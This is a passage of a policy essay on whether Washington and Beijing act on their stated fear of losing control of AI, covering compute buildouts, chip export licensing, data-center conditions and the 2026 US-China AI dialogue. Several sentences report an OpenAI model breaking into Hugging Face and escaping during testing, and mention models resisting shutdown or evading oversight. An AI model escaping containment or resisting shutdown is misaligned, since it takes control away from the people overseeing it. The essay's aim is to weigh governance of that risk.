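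Beijing has also made its companies give up some computing power. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told data centers with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and had required projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The same month, the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut some large data centers' power bills by up to half. Data centers that used foreign chips didn't qualify. Domestic chips need more electricity to do the same work, so the subsidies offset part of the cost of switching.

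The policy has exceptions. Beijing let Tencent import 10,000 H200s in 2026, although American officials had approved 15 times as many. But a government trying to build the strongest possible model as soon as possible would have taken every H200 it could get. Beijing accepted slower progress to become less dependent on Washington. That choice may have delayed more dangerous Chinese models, but it isn't evidence that Beijing fears them, because a government without that fear would have the same reason to want its own chips.

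### How large the gap is

According to Cheung and Wang, America's four biggest technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents put in less than $40 billion between them. Anthropic alone now spends on compute at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, but much of that pays for the use of other companies' equipment, so it is not strictly comparable with the Chinese total.

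Estimates of the gap in capacity vary much more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of American compute. In October, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) put the American advantage at nine to one. In November, Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave by far the highest figure for China at a September conference, and also predicted that the country's share of the world's computing capacity would reach 30% by 2030.

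| Date | What is compared | United States | China | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI spending by the largest technology companies | At least $350 billion | Under $40 billion | About 11% at most |
| May 2026 | Compute (Liang) | – | – | 5% |
| September 2026 | Share of world computing capacity (Wu) | 46% | 21% | 46% |
| October 2026 | AI compute (Parrack) | 9 | 1 | 11% |
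| November 2026 | Compute (Wang) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

Wu was probably measuring something broader than AI chips. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026) explains that Chinese authorities use "computing power" to mean the combined ability to process, transmit and store data. The other capacity estimates still differ almost threefold, from 5% to 14%. The gap between individual sites is also large, with Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia having an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

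China still has a lot of compute in absolute terms. Its National Data Administration counted 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025, including that of 42 large clusters. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so if the agency counted 16-bit operations, the total equals about 1.6 million H200s. At 40% utilization, 1% of that capacity could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in six months.

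The gap also makes China's buildout weaker evidence of indifference to risk than America's. As in the race models, a government that is far behind has reason to keep building even if it fears losing control of AI, while the leader has more room to hold back.

### The same chips can train, serve and test

A data center's size doesn't show what its owners use it for. China's first 100,000-chip cluster built entirely with domestic technology, the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, opened in the summer of 2026. If it only served users, it could meet 5 to 10% of Chinese demand for AI, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026). China would need 10 to 20 such clusters just to run what its people and companies already use. If each Sugon chip is a quarter as fast as an H200, the cluster could instead complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under four months.

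Everyday use of AI could justify an enormous expansion of computing capacity by itself. The China Telecom Research Institute expects Chinese use of AI, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), to grow 350-fold, from 100 quadrillion in 2026 to more than 35 quintillion in 2030. Even if the forecast is several times too high, a government that never wanted to train a stronger model would still need many more chips.

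American developers, on the other hand, have used much of their compute to build better models. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing. During one week in July, safety work reportedly took about 6% of the company's research compute (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If research used two-thirds of all Anthropic's compute that week, safety work got about 4% of the total. Since even a company whose chief executive has called for a slowdown uses such a small share of its compute for safety, it would be optimistic to assume that new chips go mainly to safety testing.

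The capacity may not even serve the country that builds it. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. An official who supports a new data center may therefore be helping a hospital, an American developer's next training run or a Chinese competitor.

Almost any government would want more AI computing capacity because it has so many ordinary uses, such as in hospitals. A buildout alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a government sincerely fears losing control of AI. The conditions officials attach to their support are more informative, because a worried government could set different conditions from an unworried one without giving up those uses.

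### The safety conditions that Trump revoked

The United States briefly had such conditions. Six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order to lease federal land for data centers that could train frontier models. He wanted companies to start building by January 2026 and to reach full capacity by the end of 2027, so the order was not an attempt to slow the industry down. But as the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) shows, companies would have had to accept several conditions:

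- Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site.
- Leaseholders had to follow security standards that protected model weights, among other things.
- Data-center owners or operators had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it study and evaluate models trained, run or stored there for "national-security or other significant risks".

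Biden also treated frontier training separately from other uses. Companies were to plan how to offer startups and small firms any computing capacity they had not set aside for frontier training or another purpose. Officials who can make that distinction in a lease could also use it to limit frontier training without limiting other uses.

The conditions applied only on federal land, so a company could avoid them by building elsewhere, and the departments could relax them if they judged that national security or the public interest required it. The order did not limit the size of a training run or name loss of control among the risks to test for, although its phrase "other significant risks" could cover it.

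Trump's July 2025 order revoked Biden's and put nothing similar in its place. It uses a single definition for data centers that train models, serve them, run simulations or generate synthetic data. It contains no condition about model safety, so a company that gets federal land or a federal loan under the order doesn't have to let anyone test the models it trains.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order is better evidence of American priorities than the size of the buildout, because the testing agreement would have delayed construction very little. But Trump revoked the whole order, including its requirements on clean power and labor standards, so the revocation doesn't show that anyone considered the testing agreement and rejected it. The revocation also came a year before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face.

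By June 2026 the administration wanted to know more about powerful models. That month Trump signed an order to set up a secret process for deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models", with the National Security Agency making the formal decision, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CIO Dive reported that officials would then ask for up to 30 days of access to these models before release. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasizes cybersecurity, which is mostly a concern about misuse.

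The access is voluntary, and officials are not allowed to turn the program into a system of licenses, permits or advance approval for AI, according to GovCIO's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*. So the government can now identify the most powerful models and, separately, help the companies that train them, but it has not made one depend on the other. A review before release would also have come too late for the OpenAI model that escaped during testing.

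China's AI Plus plan has a similar gap. One item covers chips, clusters and the national computing network. Another, five items later, calls for systems to monitor AI technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The State Council didn't make support for computing capacity depend on any of these safeguards. The dangers it listed were opaque models, false answers and biased algorithms. It didn't list a self-copying system, which China's AI Safety Governance Framework described a few weeks later.

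Chinese authorities attach a condition to power subsidies for data centers that protects Huawei and other domestic chip suppliers. A local government that can check whose chips a data center uses before cutting its electricity bill could also ask whether the operator tests large models for signs that they resist shutdown, but no safety test is yet a condition of support.

### Whether expansion leaves less time for safeguards

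The argument that expansion is dangerous in itself is that more compute speeds up AI research, because researchers can run more experiments at once and, increasingly, put more AI systems to work on research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute would double research speed. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year.

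Suppose that at today's pace developers would reach a dangerous capability in 36 months, and that researchers would have safeguards for it in 24. The next table shows what could happen if compute suddenly quadrupled.

| What the extra compute speeds up | Dangerous capability | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no expansion) | 36 months | 24 months | Safeguards are ready 12 months early |
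| Capability research only | 18 months | 24 months | Safeguards are 6 months late |
| Both kinds of research equally | 18 months | 12 months | Safeguards are ready 6 months early |

Even when safety research benefits just as much from the new chips, the margin for error falls by half. Some safeguards also can't be sped up with more compute. Legislatures still need time to pass laws, agencies have to hire people who can inspect a laboratory, and Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate any agreement between them. If those are the safeguards that matter, the second row is closer to the truth than the third.

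Officials who believed this would have reason to worry about a buildout even if every new data center were well run. But they would also have to think that the dangerous capability was fairly close and that a shortage of chips, rather than of ideas, was holding developers back.

### Limiting training instead of capacity

The reply is that a government can expand capacity and still limit the work that makes models more dangerous, so capacity is the wrong thing to measure. Recent disclosures support part of this argument. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If an hour on an H200 costs $2, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic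 spent on compute in the third quarter. Freezing construction would not have stopped such a run, and limiting such runs would leave nearly all the company's capacity free for other work.

But the same disclosure is a problem for anyone who wants to limit training by counting operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the LessWrong forum, argued that many proposals for international agreements assume inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to matter. If 10<sup>26</sup> operations or fewer are enough for a frontier model, there are many more clusters to watch. Another user replied that the disclosure covers most Claude models but not all, so the strongest could have used more. Even so, a fixed limit restricts less each year as developers learn to get more from the same number of operations.

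Researchers have therefore looked for other limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Two weeks later Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic welcomed shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but found drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss also does not measure what models learn in the second stage of training, when they learn to write code and solve science problems.

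Another option is to limit the share of compute that goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log everything it runs, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking them. In the paper's example, a company that isn't holding back uses 66% of its compute for capability research, while one that is holding back uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers.

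Such a limit can still slow research during a large buildout, at least for a while. If a company with 100 units of compute uses 66 of them for capability research, then triples its total and cuts the share to 20%, it uses 60, and its research slows slightly. If it quadruples its total instead, it uses 80, and its research speeds up. At Anthropic's rate of growth, the limit would stop slowing research within a year unless someone tightened it.

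Parrack argues that the United States could accept a limit of this kind because its main advantage over China is compute, not a few months' lead in research. If the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, an American laboratory could match a Chinese research effort that uses half a unit and still leave the country 8.5 units for everything else. China would have 0.5 left, one-seventeenth as much. The argument depends on export controls remaining effective and on China not pooling its compute in ways that American companies can't. If it is right, Washington can't easily say that competition with China forces it to leave capability research unlimited.

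Computing capacity matters even when training is limited, because a government can drop a limit much faster than it can build a data center. With 70,000 H200s, a company that broke the rules would need 41 days to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With 700,000, it would need about four, leaving inspectors or a rival government very little time to notice and object. A buildout can still be compatible with caution, but the larger it is, the more reliable the monitoring has to be.

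### Reports and limits that would be informative

Compute reporting would be the easiest precaution for either government to take. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has already published some figures of its own and called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how compute is allocated, how much AI research AI systems do themselves, and how well people oversee AI agents.

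The questions officials put in such a report would matter more than its existence. A government that runs a power grid wants to know how much electricity data centers use, and one in a technology race wants to know how many chips its companies have. But officials would have little reason to ask what share of computing power goes to safety work, or how much research AI systems are doing without people, unless they were worried about keeping control. Beijing may be especially well placed to ask, since its national network is supposed to match computing jobs with available capacity.

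Attaching conditions to public support would be even more convincing. Washington could restore the testing agreement for anyone who builds on federal land and add tests of whether a model evades oversight. Chinese provinces could require the same of companies that receive cheap power. Officials who sincerely hold the development-first view should accept such conditions now, because a test would hardly slow construction. Skeptics would expect governments to keep providing land and subsidies without them.

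The strongest evidence of fear would be a limit on training or capability research that covered military and state laboratories as well as companies, but left companies free to serve their customers. If the limit exempted those laboratories, its aim would more likely be to keep private companies from becoming too powerful. The rivalry view implies that neither government would adopt such a limit alone, but that either might if it could verify that the other had. If the United States adopted one without waiting for China, that would count against the rivalry view, especially while it has seven to nine times as much compute as China.

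Reporting could also produce evidence of indifference. A company might report that the share of its compute used for safety work fell after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If officials then approved more land or cheaper power for that company without asking about the drop, they could no longer say they didn't know how it was using its compute.

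## Do the same people speak and decide?

The officials who warn about AI are often not the ones who license chips or subsidize data centers, so a government can act against its own warnings even if every official in it is honest. The skeptical, development-first and rivalry views all miss this because they assume each government is a single mind that either fears losing control of AI or doesn't.

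Suppose three officials vote on a precaution, such as requiring a safety test before a chip sale. Each votes for it only if they think the risk is serious and the precaution is affordable.

| Official | Is the risk serious? | Is the precaution affordable? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | For |
| B | Yes | No | Against |
| C | No | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Against |

Most of the officials think the risk is serious, and most think the precaution is affordable, but they reject the precaution two to one. Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*. Someone who heard the majority's opinion of the risk and then saw the vote might suspect hypocrisy, although nobody lied. But the example leaves out any president or party leader who could overrule the vote.

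### Who talks and who licenses in Washington

Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side of the AI risk talks with China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. He also negotiates with Beijing about trade. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer held a video call with Vice Premier He Lifeng on topics including rare earths and farm products.

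Bessent can't issue chip licenses. BIS does, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, works under Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The two sides clashed publicly in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that uses advanced Nvidia chips to provide computing power to Chinese firms over the internet. American investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed had also diverted restricted chips to China, which the company denied.

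On November 13 Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. He said he was frustrated and that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) gives a more detailed account, based on conversations with six high-level sources. Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on November 5, but Lutnick and Kessler resisted. At the November 5 Oval Office meeting, Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. Trump said "Let's get it done", and Lutnick offered to come back with options. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick that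 day and didn't immediately comment on the rest.

BIS finally listed Megaspeed and six other companies in a rule filed on November 23. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule cites a significant risk of diversion but contains no claim that any took place. The decision formally belonged to a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can list a company by majority vote, so if the Treasury took part, the three departments on Bessent's side had enough votes. They still waited for months, which suggests that the department that drafts and publishes the rule has more power than its single vote gives it.

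Most of this story comes from Lutnick's opponents. One of them also told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately to try to change his mind about the export limits. If he succeeded, Trump's own indecision caused part of the delay, and Lutnick wasn't simply disobeying him.

The dispute is good evidence that the administration was divided, but nobody in these accounts argued about losing control of AI. Bessent wanted to keep the best chips away from China, and Lutnick worried about trade. Bessent didn't object to the H200 sales, since a week later he called the existing chip restrictions adequate.

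### The rush to approve H200s

The H200 licenses caused a separate disagreement. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve the sales faster. Two of them said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

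So someone in the government objected to at least some of the approvals. We don't know whether the reason was, for example, a buyer's military ties or the risk that the chips would speed up the race to build more dangerous models.

The day after The Information's report appeared, a BIS spokesperson defended the agency's licensing, telling ABC News that the January rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Nvidia said the review and licensing had taken more than half a year. Nvidia's statement doesn't contradict the report, because a long process can still include pressure to hurry.

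Divided authority explains the H200 sales less well than it explains the delay over Megaspeed, because Trump made the basic decision himself. Officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). *US prepared to open up exports of Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Nellis, Freifeld and Martina, 2025) reports that they saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China Blackwell chips, which Trump had refused to allow, and selling it no American chips, which they thought would help Huawei. Kessler may have approved more licenses, or approved them sooner, than other departments wanted, but he was carrying out the president's policy.

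### Who does what in Beijing

The work is at least as divided in China.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Describing or assessing the dangers of advanced models | National Security Agency, for the most powerful models | Research institutes and companies, guided by the CAC |
| Helping to build computing capacity | Commerce, Energy, Interior and Defense departments | State Council and local governments |
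| Controlling technology exports | BIS | MOFCOM, with the Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Speaking to the other government about AI | Bessent, and Trump at summits | Foreign ministry, and Xi at summits |

Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry spoke about it before the White House had formally announced it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The ministry doesn't write China's AI risk framework or decide which models companies may export. A Chinese diplomat could therefore sincerely promise human control of AI without being able to ensure that any model is tested.

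Sometimes one agency has to pursue both openness and restriction. China's state planning agency took part in MOFCOM's closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to the strongest models. In July, during these talks, it published an eight-point plan for helping developing countries with AI, as Cheung and Wang note. Tiered rules could reconcile these aims by letting Beijing share ordinary models and hold back the most sensitive ones.

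Outsiders know much less about how Chinese officials settle such conflicts, because the losing side seldom complains in public. They know of only a few cases, mostly from watching policy change. In two of these, agencies made concessions to industry. Regulators softened their draft rules for generative AI in 2023 after companies and scholars objected, and companies also influenced the wording of the 2026 export proposal, Announcement 48.

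In the case of the H200 chip, Chinese companies deferred to their government. Washington had cleared about ten of them to buy the chip by May 2026, but they held off because Beijing had told them to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Beijing later let in small quantities, and in November Stanciuc reported that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. The government made companies wait for the sake of self-reliance even though they badly needed computing power, so it could presumably also make them wait for a safety test.

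We don't know who made that decision or whether any agency opposed it. But Xi is closer to the question of AI risk than the table suggests. In 2014 he took charge of the party's central body for internet policy. The CAC, whose regulators oversaw the warning about AI competing with humanity for control, serves as that body's office.

### How far open release is a state act

Chinese officials could stop open releases, but companies decide whether to propose them, and companies would have commercial reasons to propose them whatever officials thought about runaway AI.

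Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, the company's director of product, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that the release of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. They saw that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from API access and partnerships. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li said. Trust was the other reason. Li thought a Chinese company had to be open to get into the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API". Those customers can run open weights on their own computers without sending data to China.

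Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, was short of computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their hardware, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot technicians said in May that the research team favored openness, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

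Alibaba had a similar argument. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management cared more about API revenue. According to Cheung and Wang, the disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Alibaba then kept Qwen 3.7 closed, but on July 19 it said the next version, Qwen 3.8, would be open.

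This announcement came two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, and The Strategist says the speech was the likely reason. Alibaba may also have been responding to the attention Kimi K3 was getting. If the speech was the reason, the release of Qwen 3.8 was partly a state act, even if nobody ordered it, and Xi can change what a major developer does with a few words of general encouragement. A few words about testing models for loss of control might then have a similar effect.

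Companies can keep their models closed, as ByteDance does with Doubao, though it publishes some others. ByteDance has its own popular apps, so it probably needs the publicity from open models less than a startup does. Official policy does not demand openness from everyone. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the Shanghai conference called an open-source ecosystem an important path for AI but told governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices". The Strategist points out that Xi's phrase "open source and openness" covers much more than models. In March, for example, China's state news agency used it about chip designs.

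Open release is therefore best described as a commercial decision that the state encourages and could forbid. The release of Kimi K3 is evidence of what officials tolerated, as Webster argued, but not that they wanted this particular model published. Keeping a model closed is also a commercial decision. Alibaba protected its revenue by withholding Qwen 3.7, so that choice is not evidence of caution in Beijing.

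### When divided authority stops being an excuse

Divided authority can plausibly explain a gap between words and policy only until the conflict reaches someone who can settle it. If the gap remains after that, it is evidence about that person's priorities.

Megaspeed illustrates this, although the danger there was chip diversion. Suppose a president who cares a lot about stopping diversion has a 70% chance of making sure his order is carried out, and one who cares little has a 20% chance. If we start with a 50% chance that Trump cares a lot, it falls to 27% after one neglected order and 12% after two. If he enforces the third, it rises only to 33%. Even that is probably too high, because by November Megaspeed was at the center of an espionage scandal that had contributed to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, which would have given an indifferent president good reason to act too.

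Xi has called for human control of AI in front of foreign dignitaries and at the White House, so whether to require tests for loss of control isn't an obscure question for him, as some conflicts below him may be. He can't settle every conflict, but if the CAC wanted to require such tests and another ministry objected, he could decide between them. Trump could likewise tell Commerce to add a safety condition to its chip licenses. If he doesn't, that needs less explanation, because he has called the danger a hoax.

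A decision counts as a leader's direct choice about loss of control only if the leader was told of that risk and given at least two options that dealt with it differently. Trump's H200 decision only partly meets this standard. He personally chose among several options, but the considerations that officials described to reporters were Huawei's progress and national security. A memo offering him the same sale with and without safety tests for the buyers' models would reveal much more, whichever he picked.

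In China, the equivalent would be a written instruction from Xi, or a Politburo decision, that settled a dispute over whether a company could publish a model that had resisted shutdown. The party rarely releases such documents. A more visible sign would be an order from Xi that named the responsible agency and set a deadline for mandatory tests, especially if he later punished officials who missed the deadline.

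More American evidence may come soon. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026), Lutnick backed out of a Senate Banking Committee hearing planned for December 10, but after the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him, a White House official said he would testify later. Senators could ask him whether Trump ever told him to wait on Megaspeed, which departments objected to the H200 licenses, and whether any of those departments mentioned the risk of losing control of AI.

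## Has either government accepted a cost to reduce the risk?

Neither the Chinese nor the US government has announced a binding measure that gives up something valuable to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Each has taken steps that meet one or two of these three conditions. In September 2026, they agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other about incidents.

A measure is good evidence that officials fear losing control of AI only if it is binding, carries a cost and is meant to reduce that risk. Officials can drop a voluntary measure as soon as it starts to hurt, and a measure without a cost doesn't show that they would give anything up to reduce the risk. If they accept a cost for another purpose, as Beijing did when it held back H200 purchases to promote self-reliance, they show only how much they care about that purpose.

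### What China requires of developers

In July Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. China has something in each category, but very little of it restrains a developer whose model might escape control.

The rules for public AI services are binding and costly, since a company whose model fails the required tests can't legally launch it. But their main purpose is to control political content, and they don't cover models that a company uses only internally. The AI Safety Governance Framework does address runaway AI, but no developer has to follow it.

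China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the government to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The same article promises support for AI research and computing infrastructure, but it doesn't require developers to test whether a model resists shutdown. The national emergency plan that Beijing revised in February 2025 also mentions AI safety. Planning for an AI emergency is sensible, but it delays nobody's model, so even officials who put development first should want to do it early. The plan therefore shows little about what they would give up to reduce the risk.

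Enforcement has focused on what the binding rules cover. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI, the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Its targets included face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, unregistered services and unlabeled content. Chinese regulators are not publicly known to have delayed or shut down a model because it had evaded human control. They could have done so privately, but then other developers wouldn't have learned what to avoid.

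Announcement 48, the export proposal of October 2026, so far requires only registration, and its criteria mostly protect valuable technology.

### What Washington has requested

Anthropic initiated the costliest American restriction on access to a model, giving up sales by limiting Mythos to organizations it trusted. The administration's role in deciding who could use Mythos is less clear. Even if officials pressed Anthropic to keep the group small, that would be better evidence that they feared misuse than that they feared losing control of AI, because the main danger was hacking.

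Mythos affected how both governments talked about AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote that Mythos had sharpened concerns in both capitals about several dangers, including loss of control. Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society, described a narrower worry in Beijing. According to Lee, Chinese officials at first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out, then began to fear that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

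Beijing could see restricted access to Mythos as an American advantage just as easily as a precaution. Triolo suggested that Washington at least consider letting China benefit from such models for defensive purposes. Showing concern about a shared danger in that way would have required a much greater sacrifice, since it meant helping a rival.

The government's own steps have been voluntary or preparatory. The June 2026 order lets officials ask for early access to the most powerful models, but developers can refuse. On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Setting up a task force takes officials' time but doesn't delay any models. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead it is also at least as consistent with worry about foreign threats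 as with worry about runaway AI.

In early December, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography.

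In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They didn't announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

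A pause would have meant giving up valuable research, so this request comes closer to restraint than the task force does. A pause might also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since an escaped AI system that could break encryption would be very hard to contain. But a government worried only about spies and criminals would have made the same request. The agency also breaks foreign codes, so it has its own reason to keep new weaknesses secret.

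Congress has gone furthest, though only in proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

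The SAFE AI Act comes closest to passing all three tests. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, which describes loss of control rather than misuse. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it has only one Republican backer. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). None of these proposals is law, so they show that some legislators would accept a high cost, but not that the government has.

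### The September agreement in two versions

Washington and Beijing published separate accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI in September, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the countries had "established" a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council said they had agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and both promised a communication channel for incidents.

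The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "artificial intelligence". The difference probably doesn't affect what the channel covers. More importantly, neither passage commits either country to test a model, delay a release or limit training.

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Americans used those talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That would have set at least a rough threshold, but the White House's summary of the final agreement doesn't define an incident.

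Trump had lowered expectations before the summit. In his September 24 post about leaving AI as it was, he added, "That is China's position also", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). After the summit his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration was willing to talk, but it had ruled out global governance as an outcome.

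### Whether the November exchange took place

Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that, according to people involved on the Chinese side, the negotiators had run short of time in September and left specific questions for the November exchange. The account suggested several: which kinds of model behavior count as a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information it must report them, and what happens if it doesn't.

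These questions are directly about runaway AI, since the account's example of an incident was models escaping control. The account is a commentary outlet, so its list wasn't an official Chinese agenda. Bessent's expected agenda included checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

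On November 17 the governments still hadn't announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. According to Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but its account doesn't mention the dialogue or the channel. Trump told NBC that they had discussed the subject and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He also said "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

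As late as November 24, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the next exchange was set for that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Neither government has publicly confirmed that it took place, so outsiders cannot say what it covered. The two sides may have met privately or treated the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

The Board of Trade and the AI dialogue both go back to the May summit in Beijing, but trade moved faster. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the board's first meeting, held by video on November 13, and that a working group on agriculture was due to meet soon. The new American chip rule and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive might have made talks about AI more awkward, but the two governments could clearly arrange a meeting that month when they wanted one.

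### An incident channel without a threshold

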